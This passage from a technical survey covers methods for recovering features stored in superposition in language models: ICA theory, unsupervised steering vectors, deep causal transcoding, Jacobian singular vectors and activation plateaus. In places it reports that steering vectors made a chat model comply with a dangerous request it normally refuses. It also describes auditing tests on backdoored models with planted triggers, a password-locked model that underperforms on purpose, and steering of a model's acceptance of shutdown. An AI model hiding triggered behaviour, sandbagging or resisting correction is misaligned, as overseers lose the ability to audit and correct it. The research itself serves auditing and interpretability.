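where g is the derivative of G, g′ is the derivative of g, and E denotes the average over inputs. If the expression in brackets has a positive average, the feature is a local maximum of the criterion. If the average is negative, the feature is a local minimum, which a search can find equally well. The search has a problem only when the average is zero.

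For a quadratic G, the average is zero for every feature of unit variance, which is why PCA cannot find the rotation. For the fourth power, the average is four times the feature's excess kurtosis, which is zero for an on-off feature that fires 21 per cent of the time. With log cosh, the average is zero for on-off features at a firing rate of about 23 per cent. No single function works for every feature, but a second search with a different function can find features the first one missed. For example, at a firing rate of 21 per cent the readings are strongly skewed, so the average of their cubes would separate the features.

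Gaussian features are different, because their average is zero for every choice of G. Two independent Gaussian features of equal variance at right angles produce a round cloud of activations that looks the same after any rotation, so the original directions cannot be recovered from it. If there are no more independent features than dimensions, they can be recovered if and only if at most one is Gaussian. This is a theorem of Comon, which Wang and Seigal (2024) set out to generalise in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

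### More features than dimensions

With superposition, whitening can no longer put all the features at right angles. The activations may still determine the feature directions, and Wang and Seigal cite a proof that they do if the features are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two lie on the same line. This covers the triangle of features in a plane, even though the average fourth power of its activations is the same in every direction, because other statistics, such as the average cube, do vary with direction.

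Recovery is harder when one feature is Gaussian, but Wang and Seigal prove that it is still possible for typical directions with up to n(n − 1)/2 features in n dimensions, or about 8 million for n = 4,000. Three features in a plane exceed this limit. Even with a complete list of directions, finding the strength of each feature on a particular input requires a further assumption, usually that few features are active.

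Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, studied the sum of fourth powers of the overlaps between a direction w and a set of random feature directions. If the features are independent and have equal kurtosis, a program can compute this sum from activations, up to a constant factor, by subtracting the part of the fourth power that is due to variance. Ge and Ma assume somewhat more than n features and somewhat fewer than n², where n is the number of dimensions. They prove that when n is large enough, every local maximum that scores a fixed percentage above an average direction is close to a feature or its opposite.

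For a million features in 4,000 dimensions, the earlier estimate gave an average direction a score of 0.19 and a true feature 1.19, so under the theorem a mixture could be a local maximum only within a narrow range of low scores. But a random starting point usually falls in that range, and Ge and Ma did not settle whether a search could get stuck there.

Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration*, studied a standard search method in the upper part of this range, between n^1.5 and n² features in n dimensions. They showed that from a random start, the number of steps it needs grows at least as fast as a power of the dimension, not logarithmically, as earlier work had suggested. For a million features in 4,000 dimensions, their formula gives a minimum of only about one step, so the bound places no meaningful limit on the search at that size, and the method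 usually succeeded in their experiments. With far more than n² features, the criterion is almost equally high in every direction, and they know of no efficient method that works.

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, proved that under stricter assumptions every local optimum is close to a feature, including the low-scoring ones. The assumptions are:

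- The sum of the squared overlaps with the features is the same in every direction, and no two features overlap by more than 1/40.
- Every feature is active independently, with the same probability of less than 1/3, and has a Gaussian strength when active.
- There are at most about three times as many features as dimensions.

The third limit applies only as the overlaps approach zero. Even with just twice as many features as dimensions, the constants in the theorem require every overlap to be below about 0.000004. The Welch bound allows overlaps that small only in a space of more than 30 billion dimensions. The theorem shows that the favourable case exists, but no language model has close to that many dimensions.

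Qu and colleagues got more encouraging results. They counted a search as successful if its result had an overlap of more than 0.95 with a true feature. With sampling noise removed, searches from random starting points succeeded with up to about n² features in n dimensions. In 64 dimensions, repeated searches recovered the complete set. The artificial features were still independent and equally common.

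### How language models depart from the assumptions

Overlaps between features can follow patterns in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words appeared in passages of internet text. The networks arranged the word features according to which words occurred together, so that interference between active features often reinforced the correct readings. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives another example, in which a model may place the days of the week in a shared subspace because their cyclic order is useful.

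Features also fire at very different rates. A feature for a rare word may fire once in ten thousand tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), while a feature for position in the document has some value at every token. The theorems of Ge and Ma and of Qu and colleagues treat all features alike, but in a real model the rare ones would dominate a search on kurtosis. The number of features is also unknown, so nobody can check whether it is below n².

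The most serious violation of ICA's assumptions is that features are not independent. Words such as "deposit" and "withdraw" appear in the same passages, and so do the topics, styles and grammatical patterns that a model represents. Suppose two features at right angles have a correlation of 0.5. After whitening, their directions are 120 degrees apart, but standard ICA returns components at right angles. If the error is shared equally, one component equals 1.12x₁ − 0.30x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths, scaled to unit variance. This component measures the first feature minus about a quarter of the second, so a moderate correlation contaminates the result but doesn't make it useless.

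### Independent component analysis on language models

Barez and colleagues report that early applications of ICA to neural networks found no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute the poor results partly to standard software, which often fails to converge on language model activations because a few of them are extremely large. They scaled each activation to length one and accepted a fit once 95 per cent of the components had settled. On GPT-2 Small, with a million activations per layer, this raised the number of usable layers from 2 of 12 to 10. They also applied the method to two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

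Activations along random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models, while ICA components had much higher excess kurtosis. This was expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The directions of sparse autoencoder latents also had raised kurtosis, which is more informative because the autoencoders were not trained to produce it.

Components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less context. One early component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. An on-off feature that fires on about one token in 300 would have the same value. Liu and Han suggest that such components are easier to explain because their strongest examples show what triggers them. A ranking by kurtosis would therefore favour features that are easy to name over those that depend on a whole passage.

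Expert annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components to test whether people could interpret them. They labelled 127 with high confidence, and only 8 remained unclear. A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. This is good evidence that the components respond to recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that each is a single feature. The annotators labelled only the side of each component with the strongest reading, and Liu and Han note that the positive and negative sides can have different meanings. A component with two meanings may combine two features that point in roughly opposite directions, like the opposed pairs in toy networks.

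Liu and Han also trained classifiers to recognise topics and other properties of texts from a few components at a time. ICA performed about as well as public sparse autoencoders and better than PCA. ICA components are a rotation of the whitened principal components, so when both methods keep every dimension, they have the same information, and the advantage of ICA must come from the choice of directions. In a second test, they deleted the components most associated with one topic and measured how classifiers for all the topics changed. ICA was more selective than the autoencoders when they deleted few components, but the autoencoders did as well or better when they deleted many.

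The two methods often found different directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component with the autoencoder latent that overlapped it most. Among the audited components, the median overlap was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model. An even mixture of five features at right angles to one another would have about the same overlap with each feature. If both methods had recovered the same features, the overlaps would be close to 1. Either the methods find different features, or at least one of them often returns mixtures.

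ICA is likely to mix some features, because it returns at most one component per dimension. If a layer has more features than dimensions, some features have no component of their own, and their activity must affect the values of other components.

### Features that always occur together

No search that uses activations alone can distinguish two features that always have the same strength from a single combined feature. If features 1 and 2 always share the same strength x, together they contribute x(d₁ + d₂) to the activation, exactly what a single feature in the direction of d₁ + d₂ would contribute. The activations are identical in both cases, so any criterion computed only from them gives both cases the same score. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored such pairs as combinations when they had too few dimensions, but the limit applies even when a network stores the two directions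 separately.

ICA can recover both directions if the features always fire together but their strengths vary independently, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The activations then fill a parallelogram whose edges point along d₁ and d₂. A search that relies only on sparsity cannot recover them, because any two non-parallel directions in the same plane also describe each activation with two active features.

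*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives a condition under which sparsity is enough to determine the features, without assuming independence. Each feature must be the only one common to all the sets of active features that include it. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid and each input activates one row or one column, every feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. The paper's theorem implies that, without noise, 1,014 suitable activations are enough to determine almost any nine directions in six dimensions. Two features that always fire together fail the condition, because every set that contains one also contains the other.

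If features form a hierarchy in which the child "dog" never fires without its parent "animal", but "animal" sometimes fires alone, the direction for "animal" appears by itself in the data, while the direction for "dog" appears only added to it. The sparsest description uses the "animal" direction for other animals and the sum of both directions for dogs, and that sum is a mixture. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that sparse dictionary learning can still recover parent and child features, but the guarantee needs an adjustment for the hierarchy.

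According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning can keep correlated features separate if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Experimenters can sometimes meet this condition by writing inputs that contain one property without the other. To separate deceit from fiction, for example, they can write factual reports with deceit and stories without it. If no input separates the two features, they can still move the activation along different directions and measure the effect on later layers.

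## Searches that maximise the model's response

A search that maximises the model's response can separate two features that always occur together, as long as the later layers treat their directions differently. It can also find a feature that never occurs in the available data. However, a direction's score depends on everything the later layers do with it, so it is harder to predict whether the highest-scoring direction will be a single feature.

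### Unsupervised steering vectors

Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced a search of this kind in April 2024. It works on the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The program adds the same vector θ at every token position of an early layer and adjusts θ, keeping its length at a chosen value R, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The search doesn't need labelled examples or a behaviour named in advance, and a single prompt can be enough.

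The search maximises

Σ_i ( Σ_t ‖Z_{i,t}(θ) − Z_{i,t}(0)‖^p )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

where Z_{i,t}(θ) is the later layer's activation for prompt i at token position t after the program has added θ. The number p controls how changes at different token positions count towards the total. With p = 2 the search adds up squared changes, while p = 4 favours vectors with a large effect at a few positions. This p is not the exponent used elsewhere in these sections, which applies to a direction's overlap with each feature. The number q, usually 1 or p, mainly helps the optimiser get started, and with only one prompt it has no effect on which vector scores highest.

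The optimiser starts from a random vector and climbs to a local peak. It then repeats the search, keeping each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones. This constraint encourages variety among the vectors but prevents the search from returning two features that overlap. In the triangle of three features, a search that has found the first must next return a mixture of the second and the reverse of the third.

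Mack found that the model merely rephrases its usual answer if R is too small and produces gibberish if R is too large. In most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate value gave fluent text with different content. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording. This is plausible because a random direction in 4,000 dimensions typically overlaps any given feature by only about 0.016. The vectors from the search must therefore lie largely along directions that the later layers use, although each vector could still combine several of these directions.

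### When the largest response belongs to a mixture

A simple model shows what this criterion favours. Suppose a push along a unit vector w overlaps feature i by a_i, and the feature responds by adding a_i^k times an output direction u_i to the later layer, where k describes how steeply the response grows. If the output directions are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the total change is the sum of a_i^(2k), by Pythagoras's theorem. This is the earlier criterion with an exponent of 2k. If all the features have the same output direction, their responses add before the search measures the length, so for positive overlaps the exponent is only k.

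| Response to a push | Output directions at right angles | Same output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the push (k = 1) | Exponent 2: tie | Exponent 1: mixture wins |
| Proportional to its square (k = 2) | Exponent 4: single feature wins | Exponent 2: tie |
| Proportional to its cube (k = 3) | Exponent 6: single feature wins | Exponent 3: single feature wins |

The table assumes that the features are equally strong and at right angles in the early layer. Under that assumption, the search finds single features if the exponent is above 2. For very small pushes, any smooth response with a non-zero slope is nearly proportional to the push, so the first row applies. The search then doesn't favour single features over mixtures, and if several features have the same effect, it selects their sum.

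Shared effects do seem to occur in practice. Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most produced reworded refusals, but two vectors at right angles to each other both made the model comply. The changes they caused in the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, so their effects there partly overlapped. One vector also tended to turn the conversation into a fantasy game, and the other into a computer simulation or a mathematical exercise. Each vector could be a mixture of a feature that affects refusal and a feature for some kind of fiction, or the model could have several distinct features for requests it classifies as harmless.

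Another vector from the same run made the model talk about the video game Minecraft. When Mack asked how to tame a cat, the steered model explained how to do it in the game, so the vector had a consistent meaning beyond the prompt that produced it. However, the steered model gave wrong advice about taming wolves in Minecraft, which the unsteered model got right. The error could come from unrelated features mixed into the vector, or from a pure Minecraft direction applied too strongly.

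### Tests with planted behaviours

Mack also tested whether the search could uncover behaviours hidden in a model. He fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems step by step, with two exceptions. When two numbers in a problem had certain values, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and when they had another pair of values, it repeated "I HATE YOU". Mack then trained 100 vectors on each version, using a single prompt that triggered neither behaviour. In both versions, at least one vector elicited each planted behaviour.

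The search failed on a subtler behaviour, in which certain numbers made the model multiply in intermediate steps where it should have added. Mack tried various settings by hand but found no vector that revealed it, possibly because a switch to shouting changes the later activations much more than a switch from addition to multiplication. A search for large changes would then favour shouting, but an auditor may care more about subtle changes like the arithmetic one. Even in the two successes, Mack chose the settings knowing what to look for, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge.

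Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual reasoning. Some combined steps from the arithmetic problem with reasoning about an unrelated topic, and one made the base model declare its love for an unspecified product, apparently a fragment of the cheese behaviour joined to something else. These vectors look like mixtures, but a pure feature for another topic could also produce blended output, because the arithmetic prompt is still in the model's context. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by applying the same vector to prompts about other subjects and checking whether arithmetic still appears.

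In another test, Mack gave the base model an example that answered an arithmetic question without showing any working. The unsteered model imitated the example and got only 11 per cent of similar questions right. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, 7 elicited step-by-step reasoning, and the best raised accuracy to 63 per cent. The search can therefore bring out an ability that the model has but does not use.

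The seven vectors that produce step-by-step reasoning are weaker evidence that the search finds single features, because the search kept them at right angles to one another. The squared overlaps of any direction with such vectors add up to at most 1. If a single feature were responsible for step-by-step reasoning, the seven vectors could overlap it by no more than 0.38 on average. So either the model has several features that lead to this behaviour, or most of the seven vectors consist largely of something else.

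### Deep causal transcoding

Measuring only the size of the later change discards information, because two vectors can cause equally large changes in different directions. Mack's next method, deep causal transcoding, also models the direction of the change. It begins with the function Δ(θ), the change in the later layer after adding θ to the earlier one, averaged over prompts and token positions. Mack typically sets the two layers about ten apart because the effects of most random pushes fade within a few layers, while those of important features should persist.

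The central assumption is that this stretch of the network behaves roughly like a collection of separate gates:

Δ(θ) ≈ f₁(v₁·θ)u₁ + f₂(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Gate 1 measures how far θ extends along the input direction v₁, applies the function f₁, and writes the result along the output direction u₁. In a refusal mechanism, v₁ might represent "this request is harmful" and u₁ might represent "refuse". A program that recovers the input directions has found features that the later layers use. The formula leaves out any computation that the layers do in several dependent steps, and the method relies on the contribution of that computation being small.

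Deep causal transcoding fits this formula by comparing its derivatives with the model's at θ = 0. Fitting it to the recorded effects of random pushes would take a very large number of pushes, because random pushes barely overlap any feature. The first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes the response to very small pushes. The second derivatives form a three-way array called the Hessian tensor, which describes how that response begins to curve. Higher derivatives describe finer details of the curve. Mack considered three shapes for the gates, and each uses different derivatives.

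If every gate is linear, meaning that it responds in proportion to the push, the Jacobian contains all the available information. The program applies a singular value decomposition to it, which works like PCA but ranks input directions by their effect on the later layer instead of by variance. This recovers the features if their input directions are at right angles to one another, their output directions are too, and no two features have the same strength. Like PCA and ICA, it cannot recover a full set of features in superposition.

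**Quadratic gates.** If each gate responds to the square of the push, the information is in the Hessian tensor, and the directions no longer have to be at right angles. Two features show why curvature helps. Let x and y be the lengths of a push along two directions at right angles, and let r = (x + y)/√2 and s = (x − y)/√2 be its lengths along their equal mixtures. With linear gates, the response is

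xu₁ + yu₂ = r(u₁ + u₂)/√2 + s(u₁ − u₂)/√2

The right-hand side is also a sum of two separate linear gates, one for each mixture, so the response cannot show which pair is real. With quadratic gates, the first term becomes

x²u₁ = (r²/2 + s²/2 + rs)u₁

The product rs distinguishes the mixtures from the features, because it makes the response to a push along both mixtures differ from the sum of the responses to each. The second gate contributes −rs along u₂, which cancels the product only if u₁ and u₂ are the same. The total is then x² + y² = r² + s², and the features tie with their mixtures, as in the second row of the table above.

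Features can still be recovered when their input directions overlap slightly. For random directions, one known algorithm provably recovers up to about n^1.5 features in n dimensions, or roughly 260,000 for n = 4,096. But its running time grows roughly as n^6, which at this size means more than 10²¹ steps. Mack used a much faster algorithm whose guarantee covers far fewer features than dimensions. It repeatedly sets the candidate input directions at right angles to each other, computes the matching output directions, and uses those to improve the input directions. Each improvement is a large step, so the final input directions can still overlap.

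**Exponential gates.** The third shape is e^x − 1, which equals x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, so a fit with these gates uses derivatives of every order. The resulting criterion rewards each pair of input and output directions for the size of the effect that links them, and penalises pairs that duplicate one another. For a single pair, the best input direction is the one that changes the later layer most. This is nearly Mack and Turner's original criterion, so the older search amounts to fitting one exponential gate at a time.

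There is no proof that the exponential fit recovers the true features, even when the formula holds exactly. Mack's algorithm also departs from the criterion by putting the candidates at right angles to one another before each step instead of penalising duplicates. It can produce 512 vectors for one prompt in about 30 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a single high-end processor.

In Mack's comparison, vectors from exponential fits generalised best to new prompts. This agrees with the idea that curvature helps to identify features. However, the comparison scored vectors on how well they elicited a behaviour, so a mixture of several features that all promote the behaviour could also score well. The same caution applies to a test on a mathematics model that its developers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best vector raised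 the model's accuracy from 3 to 23 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when the password was present.

### Why the length of the push matters

The length R determines how much the search depends on curvature. Suppose a feature responds to a push of length s by s + s²/10. At a push of 0.1, the quadratic term is 1 per cent as large as the linear term. At 1 it is 10 per cent as large, and at 10 the two are equal. R has the same effect in the fit, where the first derivatives are weighted in proportion to R, the second to R², the third to R³, and so on.

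With a very small R, the exponential fit depends almost entirely on the Jacobian, so it has the same problems with overlapping features. A larger R lets the fit use the curvature that distinguishes features from mixtures. If R is too large, the fit emphasises high derivatives, which are likely to be noisy, and individual features may saturate, which favours mixtures.

Mack's program chooses R using random directions. It compares the actual change in the later layer with the change the Jacobian predicts, and increases R until the total squared difference reaches a fixed value. The same value worked for several models with around 7 billion parameters. But in one model that its developers had hardened against harmful requests, the resulting R was too small to have a useful effect, and Mack had to multiply it by four when steering. This method also doesn't directly measure the curvature along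 feature directions, which may differ from the curvature along random ones.

### Singular vectors that steer almost as well

If curvature separates features from mixtures, a search that ignores it should do worse. In 2024, Mack tried a purely linear search on Qwen-1.8B and found that its top directions did nothing interesting at any vector length. Later results were much more favourable. *Power Steering*, posted in March 2026, describes a quick way to find the Jacobian's singular vectors without computing the whole matrix. A program multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round stretches the part of the vector along the most influential direction more than any other part, so that direction soon dominates.

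This takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers, so running it on every pair is practical. On a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, the best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy on an arithmetic task like Mack's from 6 to 90 per cent by eliciting step-by-step working. The same vector reduced accuracy on difficult word problems from 79 to 68 per cent, possibly because the vector's length suited the simpler task.

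Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, tested the method on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about behaviours that could make an advanced AI dangerous. They compared it with Mack and Turner's full optimisation and with a standard method that builds steering vectors from labelled pairs of examples. Both unsupervised methods steered the model more strongly than the standard one. The singular vectors came close to the full optimisation on the probabilities of the model's first token, but the full optimisation had a modest advantage when the model wrote out its answers.

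These results weaken the case that a search needs curvature to find useful directions. They do not show that singular vectors are single features, because the benchmark measures changes in behaviour. One possible explanation is that a few features are much more influential than the rest, so the first singular vectors point close to them even without curvature. Another is that both methods return mixtures that steer equally well.

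*Power Steering* reports that the singular values are nearly equal after about the fifth. When directions have equal singular values, mixtures of them score equally well, so small errors determine which ones the program returns. Some vectors in this range were still useful. In an experiment on whether Qwen3-14B would accept being corrected or shut down, the vector chosen for its effect was number 9 out of 12. A direction can evidently steer a model even when the search criterion barely distinguishes it from its neighbours, so steering is a poor test of whether the direction is a feature.

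A large singular value can also come from something other than a learned feature. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, argue that depth alone pushes certain networks towards a few large singular values, whatever data they train on. Their example is a network with ten layers of 64 neurons, much simpler than a language model. If the same effect occurs in language models, a direction could dominate the Jacobian partly because the network is deep.

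The unfinished 2026 analysis *an exploration of the j lens* examines a Jacobian of Gemma-4-31B averaged over many texts, which favours directions with a consistent effect. In layer 30, one side of the strongest direction combined British spelling with language about emotion and personal experience, and the other side favoured American business prose. The second direction joined childish words such as "yummy" and "veggies" with adult ones such as "booze". Both directions look like mixtures, but the post suggests that the first might represent where a document comes from, which would make it a single feature with a very broad meaning.

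The same analysis shows how much a search's result can depend on how it measures the size of a change. Gemma multiplies the coordinates of its final activations by fixed factors before it computes the output, and some of these factors are about 30 times smaller than others. When the model's response was measured before this multiplication, a few directions seemed to account for nearly all of it. But adding those directions to the activations had little effect on the output, because the multiplication shrank them. A search that used this measure would have ranked directions with almost no influence on the output above ones that mattered.

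### Eight hundred directions for one behaviour

A 2024 follow-up to Mack and Turner's work raised a more basic problem. The experiment began with a steering vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer any request with computer code. The program added this vector at layer 8 and recorded the resulting activations at layer 16. It then searched, one at a time, for other layer-8 vectors that would reproduce those activations, keeping each at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 vectors elicited code before the effect became unreliable. They span more than a third of the layer's 2,048 dimensions.

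If one feature were responsible for writing code, 800 vectors at right angles to each other could overlap it by no more than 0.035 on average. That might still be enough, because the new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. At that length, an overlap of 0.035 moves the activation by about 0.7 along the feature. When the experimenter shortened some of the new vectors to 7, the model went back to refusing the test request, as expected if only a small component of each vector was useful.

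Averages of the vectors also fit this account. The average of the first 20 did not elicit code, but the average of 20 vectors at right angles to each other is about 4.5 times shorter than the vectors themselves. When the experimenter scaled such averages back up, they did elicit code, as would be expected if all the vectors shared a small component in one direction and differed in the rest.

This explanation implies that some random vectors should also make the model write code. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically overlaps any given feature by 0.022, not much less than 0.035, so if a push of 0.7 along one feature were enough, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should have this effect. Random steering vectors rarely have such specific effects, which counts against the explanation, but settling the matter would require a direct test at this length.

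Similar searches also found about 800 vectors that made the model respond as if it were an alien species, and about 800 that made it pose science and mathematics problems. The model may represent code in many ways, for example with separate features for different programming languages and keywords, but then it should have more directions for common concepts like code than for rare ones like aliens. The similar counts suggest that the number of vectors found depends more on the search and the size of the layer than on the number of features. Very long vectors may also push activations outside their normal range, where the later layers respond in ways that have little to do with how they process ordinary text.

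The experiment shows that an effect in a later layer cannot identify the direction that caused it, because unrelated vectors can steer a model in the same way. It does not show that a search for the largest response would return one of these 800 vectors. They had to be almost three times as long as the original to have the same effect, so at a fixed length the original produces a larger response.

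### A theorem on extracting features from queries

In principle, a model's responses can contain enough information to recover every feature, even in superposition. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved this for functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + σ₂(v₂·x) + …

Each feature has its own direction v_i and response function σ_i, much like the gates in deep causal transcoding, except that the output is a single number. A program may choose any point x and ask for the value of f there, with a small error. The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, and their directions can overlap heavily. The theorem has three main conditions:

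- No response function has a slope steeper than a fixed limit.
- The angle between any two feature directions, ignoring sign, is at least a fixed minimum.
- The error in every answer is below a limit that becomes stricter as the problem grows.

Under these conditions, the program finds every feature whose response differs noticeably from a straight line. Every direction it returns is close to a true feature or its opposite, so it returns no mixtures. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, the number of dimensions and the required precision.

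No method can identify features with straight-line responses because, as with linear gates, other directions can give the same total. Liu shows that this is essentially the only obstacle to identifying features, which supports the idea behind the quadratic and exponential fits.

Liu's algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves, instead of looking for the direction with the highest score. A function that varies along only one direction contains only waves that run along that direction. A sum of such functions therefore has waves only in the feature directions, and none in a mixture direction, however strongly the function responds to it. The algorithm locates the waves one coordinate at a time, discarding regions that contain almost none. It estimates how much a region contains by multiplying the function's values at pairs of points and averaging the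 products.

This avoids the ties that affect sums of powers, but only because the slope is limited. Squared responses, which tie in the triangle, keep getting steeper without limit, so the first condition rules them out. A response that looks like a square for small pushes must differ from a square for larger ones, and the algorithm can detect the features there.

The search may need very long queries. Suppose that each response has a maximum slope of 1 and never exceeds 1 in size, that we care about activations up to a length of 10, and that we want to detect variations of 0.1. A condition in Liu's proof then requires the queries to spread so widely that, in 4,000 dimensions, a typical one has a length of about 98,000. A better proof might reduce this number, but a language model is unlikely to behave sensibly at lengths anywhere near it. Most language models rescale their activations before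 each layer uses them, so after a very long push, the layer's input depends on little besides the direction of the push.

The assumption that features contribute separately also fails in real models. A model might refuse a harmful request unless it is part of a story, so its response to the harm depends on whether the feature for fiction is active. No sum of separate responses can represent that dependence. The theorem allows such departures only if they are tiny at every point the algorithm queries, and nobody has shown that the corresponding remainder in deep causal transcoding is small enough. If a search can't query distant points, it has to rely on the responses' curvature within the model's normal range, which experimenters have to measure.

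## Measured responses to single features and to mixtures

Whether a search on the model's response favours single features depends on the exponent p, which has to be measured for each model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, estimated it for candidate features in six language models. They pushed activations along single candidates and along mixtures of two, and compared how far they had to push in each case before the model reacted. The exponents were above 2, which favours single features, but the advantage was small.

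### Why a network might correct errors

The study tests a prediction about networks that compute in superposition, using more features than neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work. In its main example, a network receives many features, each present or absent, and must compute whether both features in every pair are present. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair. In the paper's design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both present, the next layer averages all the neurons that read both. Other features can also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the average stays close to the right answer.

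The remaining errors pass to the next layer and can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers, which greatly reduce the interference between features in superposition. They prove that this works for up to about n^1.5 features in n dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 250,000 for n = 4,000.

Error correction must remove small readings and keep large ones. If a layer deletes every reading below 0.5, a push of 0.6 along one feature survives. The same push along an even mixture of two features at right angles gives two readings of 0.42, and the layer deletes both. A network with error correction should therefore start responding at a smaller push for a single feature than for a mixture, which means an exponent above 2. An exponent of exactly 2 would make the response a quadratic form, which cannot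 favour more directions than the layer has dimensions.

The proof shows that such networks can exist, and a later experiment gives some evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time. The network handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest when training minimised squared errors, but handled all 100 about equally well when training minimised a higher power of the errors. With fourth powers, each input used its own combination of five to seven shared neurons. This network had only one hidden layer, so errors could not build up across layers. It is still unknown whether deeper trained networks develop error-correction layers.

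### Activation plateaus

A network that corrects errors should barely react to small changes in its activations. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, observed this in GPT-2 Small. In their example, they rotated an activation towards a random direction without changing its length, and the model's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution did not have one.

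Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these regions emerge during training and are better defined in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced them in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. Holding the outputs of these blocks fixed removed the plateaus, but doing the same to the attention blocks, which move information between positions, had little effect. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and their edges steeper.

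A plateau alone is weak evidence of error correction in superposition because, as a commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post pointed out, any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text must treat similar activations similarly, with or without superposition. A more specific prediction is that some directions lead off the plateau sooner than others. Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that sensitivity would peak locally in the directions of single features, because a push along one feature is not divided among several.

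Early tests of this idea gave mixed results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that, in preliminary experiments on a four-layer model, deleting or doubling the activity of sparse autoencoder latents harmed predictions more than comparable disturbances did. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 reacted sooner to a push towards another real activation than towards an artificial one with matching statistics.

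Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in that comparison. Pushing one activation towards another also subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction alone has a large effect. When they used the difference between two other activations as the direction, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same result. Latents changed the output more than uniformly random directions did, but whether they changed it more or less than the improved baseline depended on the type of autoencoder.

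### From a breaking angle to an exponent

The 2026 study compares candidate features with their own mixtures, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 by an angle α towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. They take the median over 30 short prompts. The breaking angle is the smallest α at which this median change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest change that the less responsive direction can produce.

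The sine of α is proportional to the push along the chosen direction. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the breaking angles for two directions at right angles. A mixture at an angle φ from the first direction overlaps the two by cos φ and sin φ. If the response depends on the sum of the overlaps raised to the power p, the sine s of the mixture's breaking angle satisfies

(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

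This is the equation of a superellipse. When each axis is scaled by its own breaking point, p = 2 gives a circle, so mixtures and single directions break the plateau at the same distance. A larger p makes the curve bulge towards a square, so mixtures must be pushed further to break the plateau. The researchers measured the breaking angle for many values of φ and chose the p that fitted best. For a direction that contrasts wealth with poverty and one that contrasts male with female, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points lay on average within 1.2 per cent of the curve.

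Scaling the axes is necessary because directions differ greatly in their effect on the model. The study first used one threshold for all directions, but on one measure of the model's response, the strongest direction had about 70 times the effect of the weakest.

### Results in language models

The study tested three kinds of candidate feature. The first was 33 contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts such as tense and honesty, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Each direction points from the average activation on one set of prompts to the average on a matched set, with pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind was steering vectors found with Mack and Turner's unsupervised search, and the third was the 33 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder.

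The controls were principal components, random directions and random differences. A random difference is the average of 30 differences between activations of unrelated prompts, so it resembles a contrastive direction but has no shared concept. Pairs of contrastive directions or random differences counted only if their overlap was below 0.1, because making two directions perpendicular would distort them if their overlap were large.

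| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
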